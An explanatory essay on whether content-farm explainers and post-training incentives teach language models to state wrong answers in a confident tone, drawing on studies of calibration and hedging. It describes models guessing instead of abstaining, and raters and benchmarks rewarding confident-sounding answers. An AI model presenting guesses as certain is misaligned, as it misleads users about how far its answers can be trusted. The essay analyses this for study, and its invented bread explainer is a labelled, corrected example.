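# Do content-farm explainers teach language models to sound authoritative when they are wrong?

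## What content-farm explainers are, and what it means for a model to sound sure

A content farm is a publisher that mass-produces cheap articles to attract search traffic, with little expert checking. Many of these articles are explainers, which answer a "what is" or "how to" question for a general reader, usually in a brisk, confident tone. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from huge collections of text. The largest source of that text is the public web, including some content farms.

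Chatbots often sound as sure when they are wrong as when they are right. In March 2025 the *Columbia Journalism Review* showed several of them snippets of news articles and asked for details such as the headline, date and publisher. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and machines express doubt, reports that ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time, hedged with phrases like "it appears" in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Newer models have since replaced that version of ChatGPT. One simple explanation for the pattern is that models sound sure because so much of their training text does, whether or not it is right.

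### Fifteen dollars an article

Demand Media, a company started in 2006, ran the best-known content farm. Its largest site was eHow. The company's software matched the web's most popular search terms with keywords that advertisers were paying for, which produced titles likely to earn advertising money, as WNYC Studios explained in *News Ex Machina*. People then reviewed the titles and freelancers picked the ones they wanted to write, according to MediaShift's *Your Guide to Next Generation Content Farms* (2010). In its *Form 10-K* for 2011, an annual report to US regulators, Demand Media said it aimed to produce content with a predicted return above a minimum threshold. It also told investors that each article went through copy editing, fact checking, reference checking and an automated plagiarism check.

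The fees were so low that the checking was probably not thorough. Mangalindan (2011), in *Analysts like Demand Media. Its writers?*, put the average payment at $15 to $20 a story, so a writer who wanted to earn $20 an hour had at most an hour to research and write each one. In 2009 Poynter, a journalism institute, reported that more than 10,000 freelancers were producing about 4,000 videos and articles a day for the company. Demand Media expected revenue of about $200 million that year, with $17 million going to the people who made the content. By the start of 2012 eHow had over 3 million text articles.

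One former contributor told MediaShift (2010) that she wrote "How to Massage a Dog That Is Emotionally Stressed" without ever having owned a dog. She also hoped that nobody would follow her instructions for making gin at home, because they would probably poison themselves. This is one writer's story and can't be generalized to the whole site, but it is an example of the problem at issue, in which an author has serious doubts and the format gives her little reason to include them.

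In February 2011, Google announced a ranking change that noticeably affected 11.8% of its US queries and pushed down sites that copied others or were "just not very useful" (*Finding more high-quality sites in search*, 2011). The announcement named no company, but the Los Angeles Times linked the change to Google's months-long fight against content farms such as eHow (*Google changes search formula to push down ‘low-quality’ sites*, 2011). Google was calling the change "Panda" by the time it announced the launch in additional languages (*High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages*, 2011).

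eHow gained traffic at first, according to figures from two measurement firms reported by MediaShift (2011). In April, Google (2011) extended the change to English-language users everywhere and applied it to more of what it called the "long tail" of low-quality sites. Demand Media said eHow's traffic began to decline that quarter. Mangalindan reported that search referrals fell 20% and eHow's page views fell 12%, and that by November freelancers who had once chosen among tens of thousands of assignments a day were seeing 500, sometimes 150.

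Panda demoted pages in Google's search results but did not remove them from the web, so a program collecting text for a language model can still pick them up if they are still online. Demand Media did announce that it would remove user-submitted articles from eHow, as Adweek reported in *Coming Up Next*.

### Farms without writers

Language models removed most of the remaining cost. *AI 'News' Content Farms Are Easy to Make and Hard to Detect* (Rogers, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers further trained an old, mostly English model on 40,000 Italian news texts until it could write news-like Italian. Repeating that training would cost about $100, roughly what Demand Media paid for six articles.

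Machine-written news was growing before most people had heard of ChatGPT. *Machine-Made Media* (2023) reports that from January 2022 to May 2023, the share of articles written by machines rose by 57.3% on mainstream news sites and by 474% on misinformation sites. Both shares started near zero, so the increases were 0.51 and 1.85 percentage points. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, first counted sites written mostly or entirely by machines in April 2023 and found 49, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites*. Rogers gave the count as 1,254 in May 2025. By March 2026, NewsGuard (2026) had counted 3,006 sites and was finding 300 to 500 new ones a month.

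A French count is far higher. Jean-Marc Manach, a journalist at the news site Next, had listed over 15,000 machine-written French news sites by July 2026, most of them run by fewer than 300 operators, according to *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026). Nearly 40% of French people now visit such sites, according to GESTE's *Les sites d’information générés par l’IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026), whose audience figures cover only 232 of them. Manach's list covers one language and is five times as long as NewsGuard's, which covers sixteen, so neither is a complete count. Each depends on where its compilers looked and what proof they required.

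*DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring explainers rather than news sites. The researchers built a detector for whole websites whose prose is mostly machine-written. They scored 15 pages from each site with an existing text detector and classified the site by the spread of scores. This method wrongly flagged only 0.12% of sites from 2014, before today's language models existed. They then searched Bing for the titles of 10,000 random wikiHow articles. Of the sites in the results that they could classify, 13.6% were mostly machine-written, and about two-thirds of the queries returned at least one such site in the top 20. In Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training text, the share of such sites rose from 2.0% in late 2022 to 20.9% in the first seven months of 2026. The researchers treat these figures as lower bounds because their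 detector misses text from the newest models. They also kept only pages that passed a set of rules written for cleaning training data, so crude filtering of that sort would not have removed this text.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, counted pages instead of sites and included text that a model had only edited. Using 5.1 million pages and correcting for detector errors, they estimated that 24% of crawlable pages contained such text in August 2026, and that the share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since the start of 2025. The share was 27.5% among the least-linked domains and 11.6% among the most-linked. But the least-linked domains include a dog-walking service in Louisville and a Swedish rabbit breeder, and small businesses like these can use AI-generated text without being content farms. The 24% is therefore best read as a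 high upper bound on the share of pages that come from machine-written content farms.

Machine-written farms also make it harder to tell cause from effect. If a model trained in 2026 sounds like a content farm, the reason may be that content farms now publish text in the style of 2024 models. Visokay and colleagues say more generally that earlier models increasingly shape the style of later ones through the web. Articles from the eHow era avoid this problem because people wrote them, so their tone did not come from a chatbot.

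### The voice, and how often it is right

Here is an invented explainer of the usual kind.

> How to Keep Bread Fresh
>
> Staling is the process by which bread loses its moisture to the air. Proper storage keeps a loaf soft for up to a week.
>
> 1. Let the loaf cool completely.
> 2. Wrap it tightly in plastic or foil.
> 3. Place it in the refrigerator. Cold air slows staling.

The first two steps are sensible, but the third is wrong, and so is the opening definition. Bread goes stale mainly because its starch slowly recrystallises, which happens even in a loaf that loses no water, and happens faster at refrigerator temperature. Nothing in the wording distinguishes the good advice from the bad. The passage has a definition, numbered instructions and an unsourced figure ("up to a week"), with no expression of doubt.

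It doesn't contain the word "certainly", or anything like it. Linguists call a word or phrase that shows how sure a speaker is an epistemic marker. A strengthener raises the certainty, as in "Cold air *definitely* slows staling", and a weakener, or hedge, lowers it, as in "Cold air *probably* slows staling". "Cold air slows staling" has no marker, and readers usually take a plain statement like this to be about as confident as one with a strengthener. An authoritative tone therefore comes mostly from plain statements in an expository style, with an occasional strengthener, and it is the same whether the claims are true or false.

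Even when people use markers, they are an imprecise guide to certainty. Ulmer and colleagues cite experiments in which "possible" stood for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also hedge to be polite to a boss or sound more certain to win an argument, which has little to do with the evidence. Ulmer and colleagues also counted markers in several collections of text and found that their frequency depends heavily on the kind of text. A missing hedge may therefore reflect the conventions of a genre more than the author's certainty.

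These pages have a bad reputation for accuracy, but most of the evidence behind it can't show how often they are wrong. NewsGuard says the sites on its list frequently originate false claims, and it has good examples. One site reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to drop its Super Bowl sponsorship over the choice of halftime performer, even though Coca-Cola doesn't sponsor the Super Bowl. But an accurate site could also be listed, because the four criteria in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, are substantial machine-written content, no significant human oversight, an appearance that suggests human authors, and no clear disclosure.

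Researchers at Imperial College London and Stanford, working with the Internet Archive, ran a detector over a sample of new websites and found that about 35% were machine-written or machine-assisted. Human fact-checkers then examined claims from the machine-written pages, according to heise online's *Study: One-third of new websites are AI-generated*. They found no increase in false claims, and the machine-written sites cited sources about as often as human-written ones, according to Gadget Review's *One-Third of New Websites Are Now AI-Generated, Stanford Study Reveals*. The study covers new websites in general rather than content farms specifically, and being no worse than the rest of the web is a modest standard. Still, it is evidence against assuming that cheap, machine-written text must be full of errors.

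Explainers can teach a model a misleading tone even if they contain few errors. Suppose 95% of the claims in a content farm's explainers are true, so stating them without hedging is roughly justified. A model that learns this tone will still mislead people if it uses the same tone on questions it gets right only 60% of the time.

### Three things called confidence

The tone of web articles could carry over to a model during training. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. It does this many billions of times, with a small adjustment after each batch of predictions. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given in a fitting style, so a heading like "How to Keep Bread Fresh" tends to produce an explainer. Developers then turn the base model into the chatbot that people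 talk to by post-training it on example dialogues, on human or machine judgements of which answer is better, and on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems. Web articles influence the model mostly during pretraining.

Researchers use the word "confidence" for at least three properties of such a model. Take the question of when Demand Media first sold shares to the public. (The right answer is 2011.)

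A token probability is the likelihood a model assigns to a possible next token. After the words "Demand Media went public in", the model might give "2011" a probability of 0.7 and "2010" a probability of 0.2, treating each year as one token for simplicity. The model computes these probabilities for every token it writes, though companies don't always let outsiders see them. But the probabilities apply to particular strings, and the same answer can be written as "2011", "in January 2011" or "the year after 2010", so any one wording can have a low probability even when the model almost always gives that answer.

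Researchers can avoid that problem by measuring sampling confidence. They ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and group the answers by meaning. If seven out of ten answers mean 2011, the sampling confidence is 70%.

Verbal confidence is the certainty that the model states, either as a number ("I am 95% sure it was 2011") or in words ("it was almost certainly 2011"). A plain statement includes no explicit confidence, but a reader will infer some.

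The three kinds of confidence can disagree. A model produces "almost certainly" the same way it produces any other phrase, by predicting what tends to come next in that kind of writing. In "Demand Media went public in 2011", the model passes the most natural place for "probably" before it reaches the year, which is the part that could be wrong. So a model could have sensible probabilities for the possible years and still state every answer flatly. If explainers do teach models an unearned tone of confidence, the damage would show in stated confidence and might not affect the other two kinds.

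### Measuring the gap

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. This definition works for any of the three kinds of confidence, as long as the confidence is expressed as a number. Researchers first have to convert markers such as "likely" or "almost certain" into numbers, often using ratings from studies that asked people what probability these words convey to them.

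The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. You sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

Say a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 right (75%), a gap of 0.15. It gives the other 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 right (60%), a gap of zero. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

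This model is overconfident, but its stated confidence is still useful. Its 90% answers are right more often than its 60% answers, and a user could learn to adjust the 90s down a little. The ECE doesn't measure this. A second model that attached "69% sure" to all 100 answers and got 69 right would have a perfect ECE of zero, but its stated confidence wouldn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones.

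Suppose a third model writes all 100 answers as plain statements, as eHow does, and readers take a plain statement to mean 95% confidence. If 69 answers are right, its ECE is 0.26. If the model learns enough to get 95 right, its ECE drops to zero, even though its tone hasn't changed. So a falling calibration error doesn't by itself show that a model has learned when to sound sure. To test that, you have to compare how sure the model sounds when it is right with how sure it sounds when it is wrong.

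### Four links

The idea that content-farm explainers teach models to sound authoritative when they are wrong depends on four claims. Each could be false separately, and for different reasons.

1. The text reaches the model. Developers discard a great deal of the web before pretraining, often with quality classifiers, small models that score pages so that only the high scorers get in. These may catch content farms, or they may reward exactly the tidy, declarative prose that farms produce.

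2. The model copies its tone. The same training data contains forum arguments, scientific papers and novels, and the model has to answer a user's question in the explainer's voice and not in one of those. Encyclopedias and textbooks use plain statements too, so evidence that models copy expository prose in general would not yet implicate content farms.

3. The copied tone ignores whether the model is right. A model might take up the explainer's voice and still learn to drop it where its knowledge runs out. The claim needs the voice to stay the same on right and wrong answers, as it does in the passage about bread.

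4. The tone survives post-training. Developers reshape a model's manner heavily after pretraining. If that stage sets the tone of the finished assistant afresh, then content farms could have taught the base model all of the above and still not be the reason a chatbot sounds sure.

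## Four explanations of an authoritative tone, and what each predicts

Content farms might teach models to sound authoritative when they are wrong, but there are three other explanations. Accurate text might do the same harm, because a model copies the manner of writers who knew more than it does. The tone might instead come from post-training. Or models might learn to tell reliable text from unreliable text, in which case content farms would do little harm. Most people who hold these views wrote about training text or human feedback in general, so applying their arguments to content farms usually goes beyond what they wrote.

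### Imitation of unreliable text

During pretraining, a model incurs a penalty of −log *p* for each token, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. Over many examples, the penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 3 explainers in 100 hedge at a certain point in a sentence, the model minimizes its penalty by giving hedges a 3% probability there. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true.

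So far this applies to any plain prose, not just content farms. Careful writers hedge more when the evidence is weak, so a model could learn from them when to hedge. Content farms weaken that connection between hedging and evidence. Suppose careful writers hedge 80% of their shaky claims and farms hedge none. If half the shaky claims in the training text come from farms, the model sees hedges on only 40% of them and learns to hedge at about that rate. Without the farms, the rate would be about 80%.

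This can matter even if content farms make up little of the web, because the effect depends on their share of the text on the questions people ask. Demand Media chose its titles from popular searches. Farms have answered questions such as how to keep bread fresh many times, in much the same format as a chatbot conversation, with a short question followed by a complete answer.

A model that has learned the tone of content-farm explainers can use it for claims that no content farm made, which is different from copying false claims. A model that advises people to keep bread in the refrigerator may simply be repeating an article. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists this kind of copying, "garbage in, garbage out", among the causes of model errors.

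In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) suggest that models may mimic the language they have seen rather than express real uncertainty. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) likewise suspect that models learn how to sound confident without learning when they should. Both papers discuss training text in general, so blaming content farms in particular extends their view.

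### A model that knows less than its teachers

The mismatch view holds that any assertive text, however accurate, teaches a model to sound authoritative even when it is wrong, because the author knew the facts and the model may not have learned them. Suppose developers removed every content farm and trained a model only on a good encyclopedia. Its writers state "She was born on 4 March 1871" because they looked up the date. The model would learn the form of that sentence well, since it occurs in thousands of biographies, but might learn the date poorly because it occurs in only one. When asked for a biography, it would then write the same kind of sentence with a guessed date.

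Suppose 95% of the encyclopedia's plain statements are right, and the model copies their tone but learns only half the facts. On the half it has learned, it is as accurate as the encyclopedia, so 47.5% of all its answers are right. On the other half it guesses, and if the questions are about dates of birth, nearly every guess is wrong. Even without any content farms in its training data, the model would then be wrong about 52% of the time, in the same tone the encyclopedia uses for statements that are wrong 5% of the time.

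If the text had come from a content farm that was right only 80% of the time, the model would be wrong about 60% of the time. The less accurate source adds 7.5 percentage points of error, while the missing knowledge adds nearly 50. But a model that had learned 95% of the facts would be wrong on about 10% of questions after training on the encyclopedia and 24% after training on the farm. The mismatch argument is therefore strongest for weak models and obscure facts, and the accuracy of the text matters more for strong models and familiar facts.

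*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) makes the argument precise with a small game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert is told which box contains the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert had been told. In these records, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

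The model predicts the expert perfectly well. The trouble starts when it has to choose a box itself. It picks one at random, as the records suggest, and then predicts a prize with certainty, because in the records an opened box always held one. Its real chance is one in two:

P(prize | the expert opened this box) = 1

P(prize | do(open this box)) = ½

The "do" marks an action the model took without the expert's information. A model that ignores the difference treats its own guess as evidence about the world, which Ortega and colleagues call a self-delusion.

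Ortega and colleagues apply this to pretrained language models, where the hidden information is whatever the writer knew or intended. Once a model has written "born on 4 March", it predicts the next words from text that includes that date. In human-written biographies, the writer had usually checked such a date, so "under the sign of Pisces" becomes a likely continuation and "though I am guessing" an unlikely one. The effect should be small when the prompt reveals most of what the writer knew, and large when it is ambiguous and the model can't look anything up. They also warn that if a model's output goes back into a web corpus, training on it will confirm the model's delusions. Machine-written content farms are one way that could happen.

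Leo Gao reached a similar conclusion in a post on the Alignment Forum, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Behavior cloning means training a model to do what human demonstrators did, and in Gao's view prompting a pretrained model such as GPT-3 amounts to the same thing on a larger scale. The mathematics fits on one line:

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h), summed over every possible h

Here x is the text and h is the fact that its author knew. A model that reproduces P(x) behaves like one that picks h at random according to its probability, then writes as if it had looked h up. A model can also copy behavior that doesn't suit it when there is no hidden fact. If it is worse at mental arithmetic than the people it copies, it will use a calculator as rarely as they do, which is too rarely for its own ability. By the same argument, we should expect a model to sound too unsure on subjects where it knows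 more than the people it learned from.

The best-known version is narrower and concerns fine-tuning, here meaning the part of post-training in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, presented it in a public lecture at Berkeley on 19 April 2023 (available through Berkeley News, *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*). According to The Decoder, Schulman pictured a pretrained model as holding a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it to read answers off the graph. If the examples include "What is the genre of Star Wars?" and the answer is already in the graph, the model learns to report information it has. If they ask for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film and *Solo* is not in the graph, even a correct example teaches the model to answer whether or not it has the information, and so to make things up.

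Goldberg (2023) argues in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that training a model on an answer it doesn't know can have two effects. The model can memorise that one answer, which is harmless but of little use. Or it can learn a general habit of answering such questions, in which case the training "teaches the model to lie". The people writing the examples can't avoid this, because they don't know what the model knows. Goldberg limits the argument to questions the model must answer from memory, which excludes tasks such as summarising a supplied text.

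Several later papers took up this narrower version. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) describes it as a common conjecture. *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (2024) adds the opposite case, in which examples that answer "I don't know" to questions the model could have answered teach it to withhold information. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) approaches the problem by matching the examples to the model, for instance by replacing human answers with the base model's own or by filtering out claims the model is uncertain about. Like Schulman's talk and Goldberg's note, these papers cover only fine-tuning, where people or other models wrote the answers, so they don't tell us what effect a web article has. Only Ortega and colleagues and Gao extend the argument to pretraining.

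One reader who commented on Goldberg's note doubted that it could be extended, arguing that when training updates the whole network, the model learns the new fact along with the habit of answering, much as it does in pretraining. There would be no mismatch if every article reliably taught its facts, but models don't retain everything they read once. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate of a base model with well-calibrated token probabilities should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text, even if the text contains no errors. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

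The mismatch view is about wording, so it could still be right even if these token probabilities are well calibrated. A model can assign sensible probabilities to the possible birthdays and still produce an answer with no hedging.

### Rewards for sounding sure

Schulman and Goldberg both saw reinforcement learning as the solution. In this kind of post-training, the model writes its own answers and a person or program scores them. Goldberg reasoned that made-up answers would mostly be wrong and score badly, which would teach the model to rely on what it knows or to abstain. Supporters of the reward view think post-training often does the opposite.

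One explanation is that models learn the tone from the people who compare their answers during training. A rater may not have the time or expertise to check a claim but can always see how it is worded, and a plain statement sounds more competent than a hedged one. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) traces models' overconfidence to this bias against expressions of uncertainty. Developers train a reward model on the raters' choices, and it learns the same preference. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a plausible invention can then receive a higher reward than an admission of ignorance. Post-training adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) makes a strong version of the claim, that post-training turns a base model's low-confidence errors into near-certain ones.

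Most benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, also reward guessing, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this keeps models guessing. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 questions out of 100 and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others. If it answers "I don't know" to those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, its expected score is 64, with 36 wrong answers. Developers who choose between versions of a model by their scores will choose the one that guesses. If benchmarks deducted a point for each wrong answer, that version's expected score would fall to 28, while the version that abstains would still score 60.

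The scoring argument explains why a model answers when it should decline, but it explains tone less well. A grader who looks only at the date would give "probably 30 September" the same mark as "30 September". The raters better explain why the model leaves out "probably".

The disagreement with Goldberg is about what the scores measure. Reinforcement learning should make a model more careful if the scores punish false answers, but make it sound surer if they reward answers that sound right. According to The Decoder's account of the talk, Schulman said that raters' feedback depends on "what's convincing, what sounds right", and that raters may lack the information to check a statement.

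On the reward view, post-training can produce an authoritative tone without any contribution from content farms. A base model can write a hesitant forum post as readily as an explainer, and post-training selects the confident tone because it scores well.

### Telling sources apart

The fourth explanation is that a model's tone depends on what kind of author it infers for the text. A page of medical advice continues differently depending on whether a doctor or a supplement seller wrote it, so inferring the likely author helps a model predict the next word. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that models infer properties of the author, such as beliefs and goals, and that these inferences shape what they write. If so, a model trained on thousands of content farms has had many chances to learn how they differ from better sources.

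The next premise is that reliable authors have something in common. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts let a model group truthful sources together and write as a member of the group. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) suggests that models also learn to absorb more from text that looks useful. The reason it gives is that knowing a Wikipedia article helps a model predict many other documents, whereas knowing a post on 4chan, an anonymous forum, helps with few.

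On this explanation, a model could learn that the keyword-heavy titles, padding and unsourced figures of content farms go with unreliable claims. It could still write like eHow when a prompt resembles an eHow page, but it wouldn't have to use that voice to answer a serious question.

Content farms are a hard case for this view because their articles are meant to look like reference works. Joshi and colleagues accept that a model may use superficial features to identify reliable text. If formality is the main one, a neatly edited farm article will pass as reliable. They also cover only falsehoods that appear in the training text, not those the model invents. A model may reproduce the BBC's account of vaccines rather than a conspiracy site's and still not have learned an obscure chemist's birthday.

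The ability to tell sources apart could even make the tone more misleading. A model that has learned to answer in the style of the most reliable sources will tend to sound like an encyclopedia. Encyclopedia writers make plain statements because they have checked them, but the model would use the same tone without checking.

### Where the predictions differ

The table shows what should happen if each view were the main explanation. Data attribution, in the third column, estimates which training documents influenced a given output.

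| View | Base models | Data attribution | Removing content farms | Changing post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of unreliable text | Plain statements on right and wrong answers alike, especially for questions that farms cover | Unhedged wrong answers trace back to farm-style explainers, including ones on other subjects | The tone follows accuracy more closely | Helps only if it overrides a habit the model already has |
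| Knowledge mismatch | Plain statements on right and wrong answers alike, with most errors on rare facts | The tone traces back to accurate reference works at least as much as to farms | Fewer copied errors, but much the same tone | Helps if the examples match what the model knows, and harms if they don't |
| Reward | The tone varies with the prompt, and the model sounds less sure than the finished assistant | The tone traces back to example answers and preference judgements | Little change in the finished assistant | A large change, in whichever direction the scores favour |
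| Source sensitivity | The tone and accuracy both depend on what kind of source the prompt resembles | Farm pages have little influence on answers written in a reliable source's voice | Little change | A little training is enough to bring out a careful voice that the model already has |

Most of these explanations can be true together. Pretraining on content farms, encyclopedias or both could teach a model to state claims plainly, and post-training could then reward it for doing so. Mismatch is also compatible with a model's ability to distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones, since that ability doesn't supply the facts in those sources.

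The explanations conflict only in their strong versions. If post-training alone sets the tone, neither content farms nor encyclopedias can be the cause. If models fully separate the voice of content farms from that of other sources, the imitation explanation fails for farms. It could still be partly right if the separation is partial, since a model might discount an anonymous forum but treat a tidy eHow article like a reference work.

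Testing base models does little to distinguish imitation from mismatch, because both explanations predict the same plain tone. Removing content farms from the training text is a better test, but the result depends on what replaces them. If developers added scientific papers, which hedge often, the model would probably hedge more under either explanation. To isolate the effect of unreliable text, developers would need replacement text that is as plain as the farm articles but more accurate.

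## Do confident words track correct answers in present models?

All four explanations start from the observation that a model's tone is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. Studies from 2025 and 2026 support this, though they also find that tone gives some indication of correctness. How bad the problem looks depends partly on how researchers measure tone, because some methods ignore plain statements.

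### Measuring tone

The simplest method is to search a model's answers for strengtheners and weakeners, then check which answers were right. Suppose 100 answers contain a marker:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthener | 60 (a) | 20 (b) |
| Weakener | 10 (c) | 10 (d) |

Yule's Y, a statistic that dates from 1912, reduces the table to one number between −1 and 1:

Y = (√(ad) − √(bc)) / (√(ad) + √(bc))

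Here ad is 600 and bc is 200, so Y = (24.5 − 14.1) / (24.5 + 14.1), or about 0.27. In this example, answers with strengtheners were right 75% of the time, and answers with weakeners were right 50% of the time. Y would be zero if both groups were right equally often, and negative if answers with strengtheners were right less often.

Y can be misleading when a model rarely hedges, because Y equals 1 whenever b or c is zero. A model that hedged only twice, both times on a wrong answer, would get a perfect score even if it wrote "definitely" in 50 other wrong answers.

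A bigger problem is that the table omits plain statements. Suppose the same model also gave 900 plain answers, of which 630 were right. Y would still be 0.27, but a user who double-checked every hedged answer would catch only 10 of the model's 300 errors.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found that older chatbots seldom used words that mark confidence or doubt unless asked to. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) reports that people also tend to rely on a model's plain statements even more than on those strengthened with words of certainty.

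Researchers can include plain statements by having people or models rate how sure a whole sentence sounds. Ratings also handle combinations such as "I believe it is almost certainly 2011", which a word count would score as one hedge and one strengthener. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) collect several ratings of how likely a statement sounds and fit a Beta distribution, a curve over probabilities from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean, α/(α + β), is the average impression, and a larger sum α + β means the ratings agree more closely. With α = 8 and β = 2, the mean is 80% and most ratings are near it. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the mean is still 80%, but most ratings are close to either 100% or zero.

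People normally disagree somewhat about how certain a phrase sounds. Rathi and colleagues asked three people per language to sort a model's phrases into weak, moderate and strong certainty. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the raters' agreement was 0.45 in English and 0.26 in Mandarin.

Ulmer and colleagues surveyed 53 papers on stated uncertainty and found that 61% of the methods had the model express its confidence as a number, which is easy to extract and to score with the ECE. But most users never ask for a percentage. A model might say "60%" when asked, after giving the same answer as a flat statement, so the percentage could be well calibrated even though the tone the user saw was not.

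### What "fairly certain" is worth

A model could use confidence markers in an unusual way and still be informative. If its "fairly certain" answers were right 65% of the time on every subject, users could learn that the phrase means a 65% chance of being right.

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested whether models are consistent in this way. They prompted seven models, including GPT-4o and several smaller open ones, to include markers in their answers to seven sets of questions on subjects such as medicine, law and school mathematics. For each model and question set, they calculated how often answers with a given marker were right, then used that figure to predict the accuracy of new answers with the same marker.

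On new questions from the same set, the predictions had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.08. On questions from a different set, the ECE rose to 0.18, slightly worse than the 0.17 for percentages that the models stated directly. The markers also changed order between sets. If answers marked "almost certain" are correct more often than those marked "probably" on medical questions, the same should be true on legal ones, but the average correlation between rankings was only 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order every time.

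Question difficulty predicted how often answers with a marker such as "fairly certain" were correct. Their accuracy rose and fell with the model's overall accuracy on each question set, with an average correlation of 0.76. So you can learn little from "fairly certain" unless you already know how well the model does on that kind of question.

Even the good result within a single set is weaker than it looks, because ECE can be low when the markers barely differ in accuracy. Within each set, the standard deviation of the markers' accuracies was on average 20% of their mean, which is 14 percentage points if the mean is 70%. That included markers that appeared as few as ten times, and the figure fell to 12% when only those with at least 100 appearances were counted. Either small samples had exaggerated the differences or rarer phrases are more informative, but in both cases the phrases a user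 sees most often differ only modestly in accuracy.

More accurate models used markers more consistently across question sets, which might suggest that the problem is disappearing, but Liu and Cohan (2026) found mixed results for newer models. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, they tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They compared markers with sampling confidence rather than with correct answers, measuring that confidence as the share of repeated answers that did not contradict a given sentence.

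Liu and Cohan also treated the absence of a hedge as a marker, so their comparison includes plain statements. For most models, the ranking of markers by sampling confidence was fairly stable across datasets, with correlations of 0.68 or more, but most of that stability came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Without the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba.

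The models could therefore tell to some extent when to hedge, but were much worse at choosing between a mild hedge and a strong one. The level of confidence a marker corresponded to still varied by task. Predicting GPT-5's sampling confidence from its markers gave an average error of 11 percentage points within a dataset and 26 points across datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro had lower errors of 8 and 12 points, but its markers all corresponded to very similar levels of confidence.

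Two features of this study make the models look more informative than they would be in ordinary use. The prompt instructed them to use a marker when they were uncertain, which most users don't ask for. Sampling confidence can also be high when the model is wrong. For example, a model that gives the same wrong birthday in all ten samples has a sampling confidence of 100%. Still, Liu and Cohan found that incorrect answers generally came with lower-confidence markers. They suggest that models may use their most confident wording automatically, however uncertain they are, while less confident markers reflect more genuine hedging.

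### The same questions in a different setting

Ulmer and colleagues put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial chatbots, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in different social settings. The model played an employee trying to impress a boss, a suspect trying to seem innocent to an interrogator, or a citizen addressing a monarch. A neutral version gave it no role. If tone depended mainly on what a model knows, it should change little between these versions.

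In the neutral version, most of the chatbots expressed certainty in either words or numbers, but not both, or did not express it at all. In the strict hierarchies, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. Calibration also changed, and the expected calibration error (ECE) of their stated percentages reached 0.44 in the worst case. Ulmer and colleagues also report that Yule's Y ranged from a perfect match between certainty markers and accuracy to an inverse relationship.

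The Y values need some caution because the formula printed in the paper pairs the counts differently from the standard one. For the example table above, it gives −0.55 instead of 0.27. This may be only a misprint, since the paper's description of what 1 and −1 mean fits the standard formula. The ECE figures don't have this problem, but the 0.44 is the worst result from a test that included instructions to impress someone. It shows how far a setting can distort a model's confidence, not how large the error usually is.

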